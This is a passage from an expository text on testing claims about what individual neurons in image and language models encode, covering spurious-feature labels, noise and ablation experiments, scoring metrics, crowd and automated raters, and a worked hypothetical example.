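where $w_{i,j}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to category $i$, and $\bar r_j(i)$ is the neuron's average activation over the training images that the robust network assigns to that category. If a neuron averages 2 on those images and has a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the score on average.

The earlier project chose neurons whose activations helped to predict the classifier's errors. That method misses a cue that always leads to the right answer. For example, if a network uses water to classify every duck correctly, there are no errors to predict.

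This selection step is evidence of use, the last of the four claims someone can make with a label, because these neurons raise the category's score in the robust network. It doesn't show that they help tell categories apart, since a neuron with the same activation for every photograph could also have a high average contribution.

Five workers then judged each pair of a category and a neuron. One panel described the category with its name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. The other showed the neuron in three ways:

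- the five images that activated it most, out of those the robust network assigned to the category
- heatmaps of the same images, with the areas where the neuron was most active in red
- altered copies of the images, in which 25 steps of gradient ascent had raised the neuron's activation

The altered copies can help when a heatmap is ambiguous. For one neuron, the red area covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image suggested that the wires mattered.

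Workers said whether the red area was on the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. The neuron was labeled "core" for that category if at least three workers chose the main object, and "spurious" if at least three chose either of the other answers. A three-to-two vote therefore gives the same label as a unanimous one.

The researchers first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still a dog. The researchers later defined a core attribute as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious attribute as one that tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it. The labels therefore depend on how the question defines the terms, even when the neuron and the images stay the same.

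The human labels also give less information than a concept label does. Five workers can agree that the red area is on a duck's head without agreeing on whether the neuron responds to beaks, green feathers or round shapes.

The study covered 232 categories, chosen mostly for unusually high or low accuracy. Of the 1,160 pairs, 1,000 were labeled "core" and 160 "spurious". At least one neuron was labeled spurious in 93 categories, and all five neurons were labeled spurious in three of these categories, "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

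Workers seem to have made little use of the recognisable altered images when voting, although these images are a main reason for using a robust network. In explaining their votes, they wrote "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", which referred to the altered images, 29 times. Their instructions allowed them to ignore the altered images unless the red area overlapped several objects. The method rescales each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so the most active area is red even in an image that barely activates the neuron.

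### Does the attribute persist beyond five images?

Since the workers saw only five images per neuron, Singla and Feizi checked whether the neuron highlights the same attribute in more of the category's photographs. For each of the 160 spurious pairs, they took the 65 training photographs in the category (about 5 per cent) that activated the neuron most. Workers compared heatmaps for the top five of these with heatmaps for the bottom five. For 152 pairs, or 95 per cent, a majority of workers judged that the focus was the same.

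Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 categories and repeated the check over the top 20 per cent of each category's photographs:

| Label | Pairs | Same attribute in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 4,370 | 96.5% |
| Spurious | 630 | 86.8% |

The figure for spurious neurons is lower than the original 95 per cent, though the second study also covered more categories and asked an extra question. One likely reason for the gap between the two rows is that nearly every photograph of a category shows its main object, while lower-ranked photographs may lack a cue such as water.

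Both checks support the claim that the concept is present in images that activate the neuron, but only within one category and the upper part of its activation range. They don't test whether the neuron responds whenever the concept is present, because a duck on water that hardly activates the neuron is never sampled. Singla and Feizi also don't describe any control trials with heatmaps from two different neurons, which would have shown how readily workers answer "same" when the neurons differ.

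### Adding noise to the marked regions

The next check was whether an ordinary classifier depends on the regions that the neurons mark. Singla and Feizi added random noise $z$ to a photograph $x$, scaled at each pixel by the heatmap $m$:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

With noise at $\sigma = 0.25$, people can still see what the photograph shows. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified about 95 per cent of clean "drake" images correctly. Noise in the regions of either spurious neuron, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41 percentage points, while noise in the regions of any core neuron lowered it by less than 5. In 34 of the 93 categories with a spurious neuron, noise in some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region.

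A heatmap that covers a large background puts more noise into the image than one that covers a beak. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for 15 of these categories, raising $\sigma$ in the core region until the total amount of noise was similar. They report similar trends, but their own figures are mixed. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the categories:

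| Category | Spurious region | Core region, same $\sigma$ | Core region, similar total noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 43.1 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 36.9 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 27.7 | 0 | 41.5 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 21.5 | 0 | 38.5 |

In four of the first ten categories they list, including the last three here, noise in the core region does more damage when the total noise is equal, although in one case the difference is a single photograph. Neither comparison is neutral, because equal $\sigma$ puts more total noise into the larger region and equal totals put stronger noise into the smaller one. The result for "drake" holds in both comparisons, but many of the other gaps may depend on how the noise was set.

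Across four ordinary networks, accuracy fell by similar amounts when noise was added to core and spurious regions, and Singla and Feizi concluded that these networks don't distinguish between the two. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi later criticised this measure because it used different photographs for the two kinds of region and the regions could overlap. In the revised version, every photograph has a core region, and everything outside it counts as spurious. On this measure, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was 52 per cent accurate with noise outside the core region and 12 per cent accurate with noise inside it, so it depended more on the object. But the revised measure no longer uses the workers' spurious labels, so it can't confirm them.

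The same study found that adversarial training made ResNets rely somewhat more on regions outside the object. A cue that matters in the robust network may therefore matter less in an ordinary one, so researchers need to test the cue in the ordinary network.

The noise experiments provide evidence that a region affects the classifier's decision, but little evidence about the neuron that marked the region. To support a causal claim about the neuron, the researchers would have had to measure how the noise changed its activation, but they measured accuracy instead. The experiments also can't show that the ordinary ResNet-50 uses the neuron, because the neuron belongs to another network.

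### From one category to the whole dataset

Workers judged each neuron on images that the network had assigned to one category. An ImageNet category has about 1,300 training photographs, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the dataset, so a label that is right for those photographs can still be wrong for the rest.

Suppose a neuron is active for 60 photographs of drakes, all of which show water. It is also active for 3,000 photographs from other categories, 1,200 of which show water. Then

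$$P(\text{water}\mid\text{active, drake}) = \frac{60}{60} = 100\%, \qquad P(\text{water}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{60+1{,}200}{60+3{,}000} \approx 41\%$$

The persistence check estimates something like the first number. Someone who calls the neuron a water detector is making a claim about the second.

A neuron often receives labels for several categories. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi describe one that is spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. These labels are consistent if the neuron responds to mountains, as they think likely, because a mountain is part of a volcano but not of a marmot. The neuron that seemed to be used for both zebras and spatulas is harder to explain with a single concept. The labels "core" and "spurious" don't distinguish these two cases, because each label only describes how the highlighted region relates to one category's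 object.

A related criticism in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) is that, with 2,048 neurons for 1,000 categories, some neurons receive labels for several categories whose images look quite different. In *Salient ImageNet*, for instance, neuron 961 is labelled spurious for "missile", "projectile" and "sandbar". It may respond to sky in all three, but the workers' votes don't establish that.

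The psychophysics experiments on a robust ResNet-50 can't fill this gap, because their results include no separate score for the penultimate layer. The query images also came from the whole dataset, so the experiments didn't test whether people can tell which of two drake photographs activates a neuron more.

### Does finding a spurious cue require a full account of the neuron?

The project has a good defence against much of this, because its aim was to find cues that could mislead a classifier. For that, it is enough that a neuron marks water in photographs of drakes and that the water affects the decision. What the neuron does for spatulas is irrelevant, and even a mistaken label can lead to a useful test. The defence works as long as nobody uses the label for other categories and someone tests the cue itself.

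*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang and Moayeri, 2022) sorts photographs only within a category, by the activation of neurons that people labelled spurious, then compares a classifier's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. The categories with large gaps tended to be the same across 89 networks. The neurons therefore measure something that matters for the accuracy of networks other than the one they came from, though it may not be the cue people named. For example, ducks photographed away from water may also be in unusual poses, which could account for the gap.

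Neuhaus and colleagues tested cues more directly, using real photographs that show the cue without the object. They call a cue harmful if it alone can make a network choose the object's category. Four networks classified bird feeders as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". This test doesn't depend on anyone labelling a neuron correctly.

They also started from the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50 to find candidates, but used combinations of neurons. For each category, they computed every neuron's contribution to the score, then the principal components of these contributions, which capture how the contributions vary between photographs. *Salient ImageNet* had ranked neurons by their average contribution, which favours whatever most photographs of a category share. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15 per cent of the hummingbird photographs.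 If it added 3 points to the score in those photographs and nothing in the others, its average contribution would be only 0.45. In the robust network that Singla and Feizi had used, the five highest-ranked neurons for "hummingbird" all picked out similar photographs, and none revealed the feeder.

The method still used human judgment. One researcher looked at ten components for each of the 1,000 categories, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked every component marked as spurious. They agreed that 322 components, across 233 categories, were spurious. For 100 of these components, the researchers collected 75 photographs each from OpenImages, a separate collection of 9 million images, and in a few cases added some from Flickr. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the spurious cue without the object.

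The results confirm some of the earlier labels. Both projects found that water jets are a spurious cue for "fireboat", and Neuhaus and colleagues report that networks misclassify many fountains with water jets as fireboats. But the earlier project had reported no spurious neuron for 46 of the 100 categories, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". The cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found for these three also mislead the robust network that the earlier project had inspected. Five neurons labelled "core" therefore don't show that a category is free of spurious cues. Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 categories from those where they had found a cue, so 46 per cent isn't an overall miss rate. The earlier project also reported spurious neurons in more categories, 357, using a weaker criterion.

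The dataset also can't show how often a cue misleads a network, because a photograph entered it only if at least two of four networks had already assigned it to the wrong category. It does establish that such errors occur in ordinary photographs, and it allows comparisons between networks. On average over the 100 categories, the earlier project's robust ResNet-50 assigned the category a higher probability for a genuine photograph than for a cue-only photograph 65 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a vision transformer trained on the same ImageNet categories.

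Neuhaus and colleagues also intervened on the network by removing the positive contribution of each component labelled spurious from the category's score. They matched the components to similar directions in other networks. For the earlier project's robust ResNet-50, the 65 per cent rose to 76, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.9 to 57.2 per cent. This is direct evidence that the network uses these components, since removing their contribution changed its decisions in the expected way. The evidence concerns combinations of neurons within one category, so it does not establish what any single neuron in a combination encodes.

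## How can a claim about a neuron be tested more soundly?

To find out what a neuron encodes, a researcher has to score how well a label matches the neuron's activations over a whole dataset. Researchers have used many scores, and some hardly change when half of the labels are wrong.

### Two lists and a score

Oikarinen and colleagues fit evaluations from 19 studies into one scheme that computes a score from two vectors. The activation vector $a$ lists the unit's activation on every image. The concept vector $c$ lists, for each image, either a 1 or 0 for whether it shows the concept or the share of raters who saw the concept there.

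Showing raters a unit's top-activating images fits the scheme, but the score then uses only the entries of $c$ for those few images. The scheme also makes other choices explicit, such as who supplies $c$ and which images the lists cover. Those images shouldn't include the ones that suggested the label, because the researcher chose the label to fit them.

### Damaging a correct label

A good score should fall when a correct label becomes too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests on this idea, both starting from the label that best describes a neuron. The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by changing each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad by changing random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles.

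All scores are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. This must hold for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

Suppose a simulated unit fires for all 50 lighthouses among 50,000 photographs and for nothing else. The damaged labels then score as follows:

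| Score | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(concept \| active) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| P(active \| concept) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of images on which the label and the unit agree. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two conditional probabilities. IoU is the number of images that both activate the unit and show the concept, divided by the number that do at least one.

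Of the 18 scores tested, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC passed. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall while varying the cut-off for counting the concept as present.

Most of the other scores failed because concepts are rare. In the lighthouse example, the unit and the label agree on 49,950 photographs without lighthouses, so accuracy stays near 1 however the label is changed. When a unit fires on more than a tenth of the images, every score except P(concept | active) passes the extra-labels test.

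AUC, the probability that an active image fits the explanation better than an inactive one, failed the extra-labels test. This failure affects the forced-choice experiments, because Oikarinen and colleagues class the score used in those experiments as close to AUC. A participant who thinks that a dog unit responds to animals will usually choose the right query, because the other query rarely shows an animal, so her score can't show that her idea is too broad.

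Errors in real labels aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real concepts, replacing a category with a broader one such as "animal" or with part of itself. The same five scores passed these tests too.

Passing is only a minimum requirement, because cosine similarity passes even though it depends on a unit's average activation, which the next layer can easily cancel out. In one test, the researchers measured how well each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Adding 1 to every activation lowered cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04 in their table (their text gives an even larger drop). Correlation's result didn't change, because correlation subtracts the average first.

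Correlation also did best on neurons with known concepts, mostly output units, scoring 0.88 on the same measure. P(concept | active) scored only 0.67. But P(active | concept), which had failed the missing-labels test, scored 0.80, close to the 0.81 for F1 and IoU. A score that fails a test can therefore still help choose between very different labels.

### Correlation on eight photographs

Pearson correlation measures whether the activation tends to be above its average when the concept is present and below it when the concept is absent:

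$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each list. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Here are eight invented photographs for unit 212, with three candidate labels:

| Photograph | Activation | "dog" | "animal" | "dog or front of a car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
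| Boxer facing the camera | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Terrier facing the camera | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Front of a car | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poodle in profile | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3.5. The label "dog" has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Multiplying the two deviations for each photograph and averaging the products gives 1.125, so

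$$\rho_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1.125}{3.5 \times 0.484} \approx 0.66$$

The same calculation gives 0.43 for "animal" and 0.86 for "dog or front of a car". A rater who saw only the two most activating photographs would have accepted all three labels. Even the best label scores below 1, because it applies equally to the boxer and the poodle, while the unit responds to them very differently.

### Raters who see more than the top

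Calculating the correlation requires a label for every image. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three crowd workers judge each of the dataset's 50,000 photographs would cost about 600 dollars for a single unit and label. They found two ways to reduce this cost.

The first is importance sampling. In a random sample of 90 photographs from the lighthouse dataset, there is a 91 per cent chance of finding no lighthouse at all, and then nobody can estimate the correlation. The researchers instead draw informative photographs more often and correct for this afterwards. If $p$ is the uniform probability of drawing a photograph and $q$ the new one, then

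$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

where $h(x)$ is the photograph's contribution to the correlation. If the program draws lighthouses 100 times as often as before, each one counts for a hundredth as much.

The most informative photographs are those where $h(x)$ is far from zero, but computing $h(x)$ requires a label, which the raters haven't provided yet. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to guess the label. With this method, they needed roughly 30 times fewer photographs than with uniform sampling to get about the same error. The correction works on average, but the estimate from a small sample can still be wrong. If SigLIP fails to detect a lighthouse that doesn't activate the unit, the program will rarely draw that photograph, and will give it a very large weight when it does.

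The second problem is that raters make mistakes. In a trial with five units chosen for their clear concepts, individual workers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. Suppose they make errors at this rate on every photograph in the lighthouse dataset. One rater would correctly mark about 43 lighthouses and wrongly mark about 6,500 other photographs. Even the perfect lighthouse unit would have a correlation of only 0.07 with that rater's labels. A majority vote among three raters would still wrongly mark about 2,300 photographs. Real raters probably make fewer mistakes on a photograph of a sofa than on one of a water tower, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but the arithmetic is similar for any rare concept.

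The researchers' solution is to treat each answer as evidence and combine it with a prior probability $\pi$ that the photograph shows the concept. If $y$ of $m$ raters say yes and each errs with probability $\eta$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{concept}\mid y) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

With an error rate of 13 per cent, two yes answers make the concept 98 per cent likely to be present if the prior was 50 per cent, but only 31 per cent likely if the prior was 1 per cent. The researchers took the prior for each photograph from SigLIP and needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. When they used a prior of 1 per cent for every photograph, the method did little better than a majority vote, so most of the saving comes from SigLIP's estimates.

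Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720. The study covered 100 random units in each of two networks, with 90 photographs per label and two raters per photograph.

### Which labelling methods did best?

The study compared five automatic methods, each limited to one explanation per unit. Linear Explanations, from Oikarinen and Weng's 2024 paper, normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also pick from a list of concepts. Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to describe the images that activate the unit most. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test its hypotheses.

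The table gives average correlations. For the "raters" columns, every photograph had the same prior, and for the other two, the prior came from SigLIP:

| Method | ResNet-50, raters | ResNet-50, raters and SigLIP | Vision transformer, raters | Vision transformer, raters and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
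| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Linear Explanations leads in every column, though perhaps not as clearly as Oikarinen and colleagues say. The version they tested used SigLIP to choose its labels, so a prior from SigLIP may favour it. In the columns with a uniform prior, it leads the next method by 0.02 to 0.03, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02. That lead could be noise, although comparing the methods on the same units makes it somewhat more reliable than those errors suggest. Two of the researchers had developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect.

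The low scores are more striking than the ranking. A label with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4 per cent of the variance in a unit's activation. Rater errors lower the scores, and a single concept can't describe a polysemantic unit, but most of these labels are still far from a full description.

The researchers suggest that Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA did poorly in part because they focus on highly activating images, which makes their labels too specific. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations was designed to explain the whole range of activations.

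### Do automated judges remove the human problem?

SigLIP can also replace the raters completely. On the vision transformer, it ranked the five methods in the same order as the raters. On the ResNet-50, it put Describe-and-Dissect fourth, while the raters with a uniform prior put it second. An automated judge makes it practical to label every photograph, but it may repeat the same mistake on thousands. If a labelling method relies on the same judge, its labels will match those mistakes.

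Research on language models had already shown how an automated score can mislead. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score each explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation on each word of ten texts, and a program computed the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Five of the texts were among those that activated the neuron most strongly, and the other five were random.

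*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 explanations with GPT-4 scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6 per cent of the neurons achieved. It tested each one on new sentences that contained the concept and on sentences that activated the neuron. On average, P(active | concept) was 0.64 and P(concept | active) was 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another. Counting any activation above zero as active is a strict standard for a neuron with many weak activations. But among these explanations, a higher GPT-4 score didn't go with a better result on the new sentences (a correlation of −0.1).

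Their explanation is simple. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If $r$ is the share of texts that contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

$$1-(1-r)^5 \approx 5r$$

If $r$ is one in a thousand, the score has a 99.5 per cent chance of missing the error. Oikarinen and colleagues later found that correlation passes their extra-labels test with uniform sampling but fails it when half of the sample comes from the top of the ranking.

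Using a newer language model as the judge doesn't fix a flaw in how the test items are made. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored evaluations of 500 features from a sparse autoencoder. A language model had judged whether the marked words in a text fitted an explanation of the feature. The software had cropped the texts in which the feature was active so that the strongest activation was usually in the middle.

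A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle position is marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing. The stored files don't record which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the software placed the marks in the inactive texts at random, the rule would score only 0.880, which isn't reliably better than the language models. Another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969 and doesn't depend on where the marks were placed.

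This doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut. In the few cases where the middle mark pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. Chen also compared scores from the cropped texts with scores from ordinary texts, using a different judge and task, and couldn't show that cropping changed which features scored best. But a score of 0.838 is poor evidence that an explanation is good when a rule that doesn't use the explanation can score higher.

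Chen recommends cutting texts at random positions, reporting the best score that a rule can get without the explanation, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled between features. On ordinary texts, one commercial model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An automated judge can therefore use an explanation, but researchers have to check that it does. Chen also found a more basic mistake in delphi, a newer program for such evaluations, where 10 of the 50 test examples for a feature had also been used to write the explanation.

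For images, automated methods can also create new tests. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* generates images from a proposed concept and measures how the unit responds. Testing with generated images of a concept is a positive hypothesis test, so it is unlikely to show that a label is too narrow. *LINE* (2026) uses an image-editing model to remove only the named object, such as a barometer, from a photograph and measures how far the activation falls. This tests cause more directly than any correlation does, provided the edit leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

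### Does the network use the unit?

A label can match a unit's activations perfectly even if every later layer ignores the unit. The usual test is ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero and measures what changes. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) measures the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y\mid x;\; a_k \leftarrow 0)\big]$$

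It compares this with a ranking based on how much a neuron's activation reveals about the type of input. The two rankings can disagree because the second involves no changes inside the model.

Ablation results depend on which output one measures. Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), gave each unit a selectivity index, which is 0 if the unit's average activation is the same for all categories and 1 if it is active for only one. The index poorly predicted how much removing a unit would hurt overall accuracy. In reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reported that removing one unit can cause a large drop in accuracy for a single category.

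Both results can be true. Each ImageNet category makes up a thousandth of the photographs, so a network that can no longer recognise one category loses at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. A researcher who ablates a "dog face" unit should therefore check accuracy on the dog breeds separately. But selectivity only weakly predicts even these losses. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any category. Some highly selective units were critical for a category, but many were unimportant.

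An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous. If several units carry the same information, removing one may do no harm even if the network normally uses it. Leavitt and Morcos cite this redundancy in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) as a reason single-unit ablations are hard to interpret. They also point to a study that removed many units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial, which the single ablations had not shown.

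Huang and colleagues replaced the activations of some neurons with the values those neurons have for a different input, which is a more specific intervention than setting them to zero. For example, a model processes "The year after 2023 is" with values taken from the same prompt for the year 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The researchers tested GPT-2 XL on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons that GPT-4's explanations linked to a concept worked about as well as replacing those of randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the concept worked much better, but it took hundreds of them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

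Ablation alone doesn't test whether a unit's label is correct. If a unit labelled "dog face" actually responds to fur, and the network uses fur to recognise dogs, removing the unit will hurt accuracy on dogs, just as it would if the label were right. A claim that the network uses a unit to detect dogs' faces needs evidence about both what activates the unit and how the unit affects the network's output.

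### One label, tested on one unit

In this invented example, a researcher wants to certify unit 212 as a dog-face detector. She first writes down that a photograph shows a dog's face only if both the eyes and the muzzle of a real dog are visible, so wolves and toys don't count. She also sets the threshold for "active" at half the unit's maximum activation, and decides that the label fails if fewer than 80 per cent of the photographs that make the unit active show a dog's face.

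She then runs the network on 50,000 photographs that played no part in choosing the label and draws 100 at random from each of three activation bands:

| Activation | Photographs in the band | Dogs' faces among 100 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above half the maximum | 500 | 62 | 310 |
| Between a tenth and half | 4,500 | 12 | 540 |
| Below a tenth | 45,000 | 1 | 450 |

P(concept | active) is 62 per cent, so the label fails. The estimate of P(active | concept) is 310 out of 1,300, or 24 per cent, but it is very uncertain because the one face she found in the lowest band stands for 450 faces. Had she found none there, the estimate would have been 36 per cent, and had she found three, 14 per cent. To narrow this range, she would need to sample many more photographs from the lowest band, or use importance sampling to find the faces in it.

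The raters see the 300 photographs in random order, without the activations, and know nothing about the unit. They answer whether each photograph shows a dog's face by her definition. She mixes in photographs with known answers to measure the raters' error rate. If that rate is 13 per cent, a majority vote among five raters will wrongly find a face in about 2 per cent of the photographs without one, which would ruin the estimate for the lowest band. A careful second judge, who also doesn't know the activations, therefore checks every photograph that the majority marked as showing a face.

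Random photographs contain few of the cases most likely to expose a wrong label, so she collects near misses separately: 40 dogs from behind, 40 cats' faces and 40 fur rugs. The unit is active for 28 of the dogs from behind, so it can be active without a visible face. She leaves the near misses out of the percentages because they are not a random sample. She also removes only the face from some of the photographs of dogs' faces and measures how the activation changes.

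She computes the correlation between the label and the activations, weighting each photograph by the number of photographs it represents (5, 45 or 450). For comparison, she computes the same correlation for random directions in the layer, and for unit 212 with the labels of other units. If she also wants to claim that the network uses the unit, she removes it and compares how much accuracy drops on dog breeds with how much it drops on other categories. She repeats this with other units that are about as active.

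She reports the failed result and describes the 38 active photographs without a dog's face, 24 of which show the fronts of cars. "Dog or front of a car" now looks like a better label, but she got the idea from these photographs, so she has to test it on new ones. She also reports how many units she tested. If unit 212 was the most promising of 30, readers need the results for the other 29 too.
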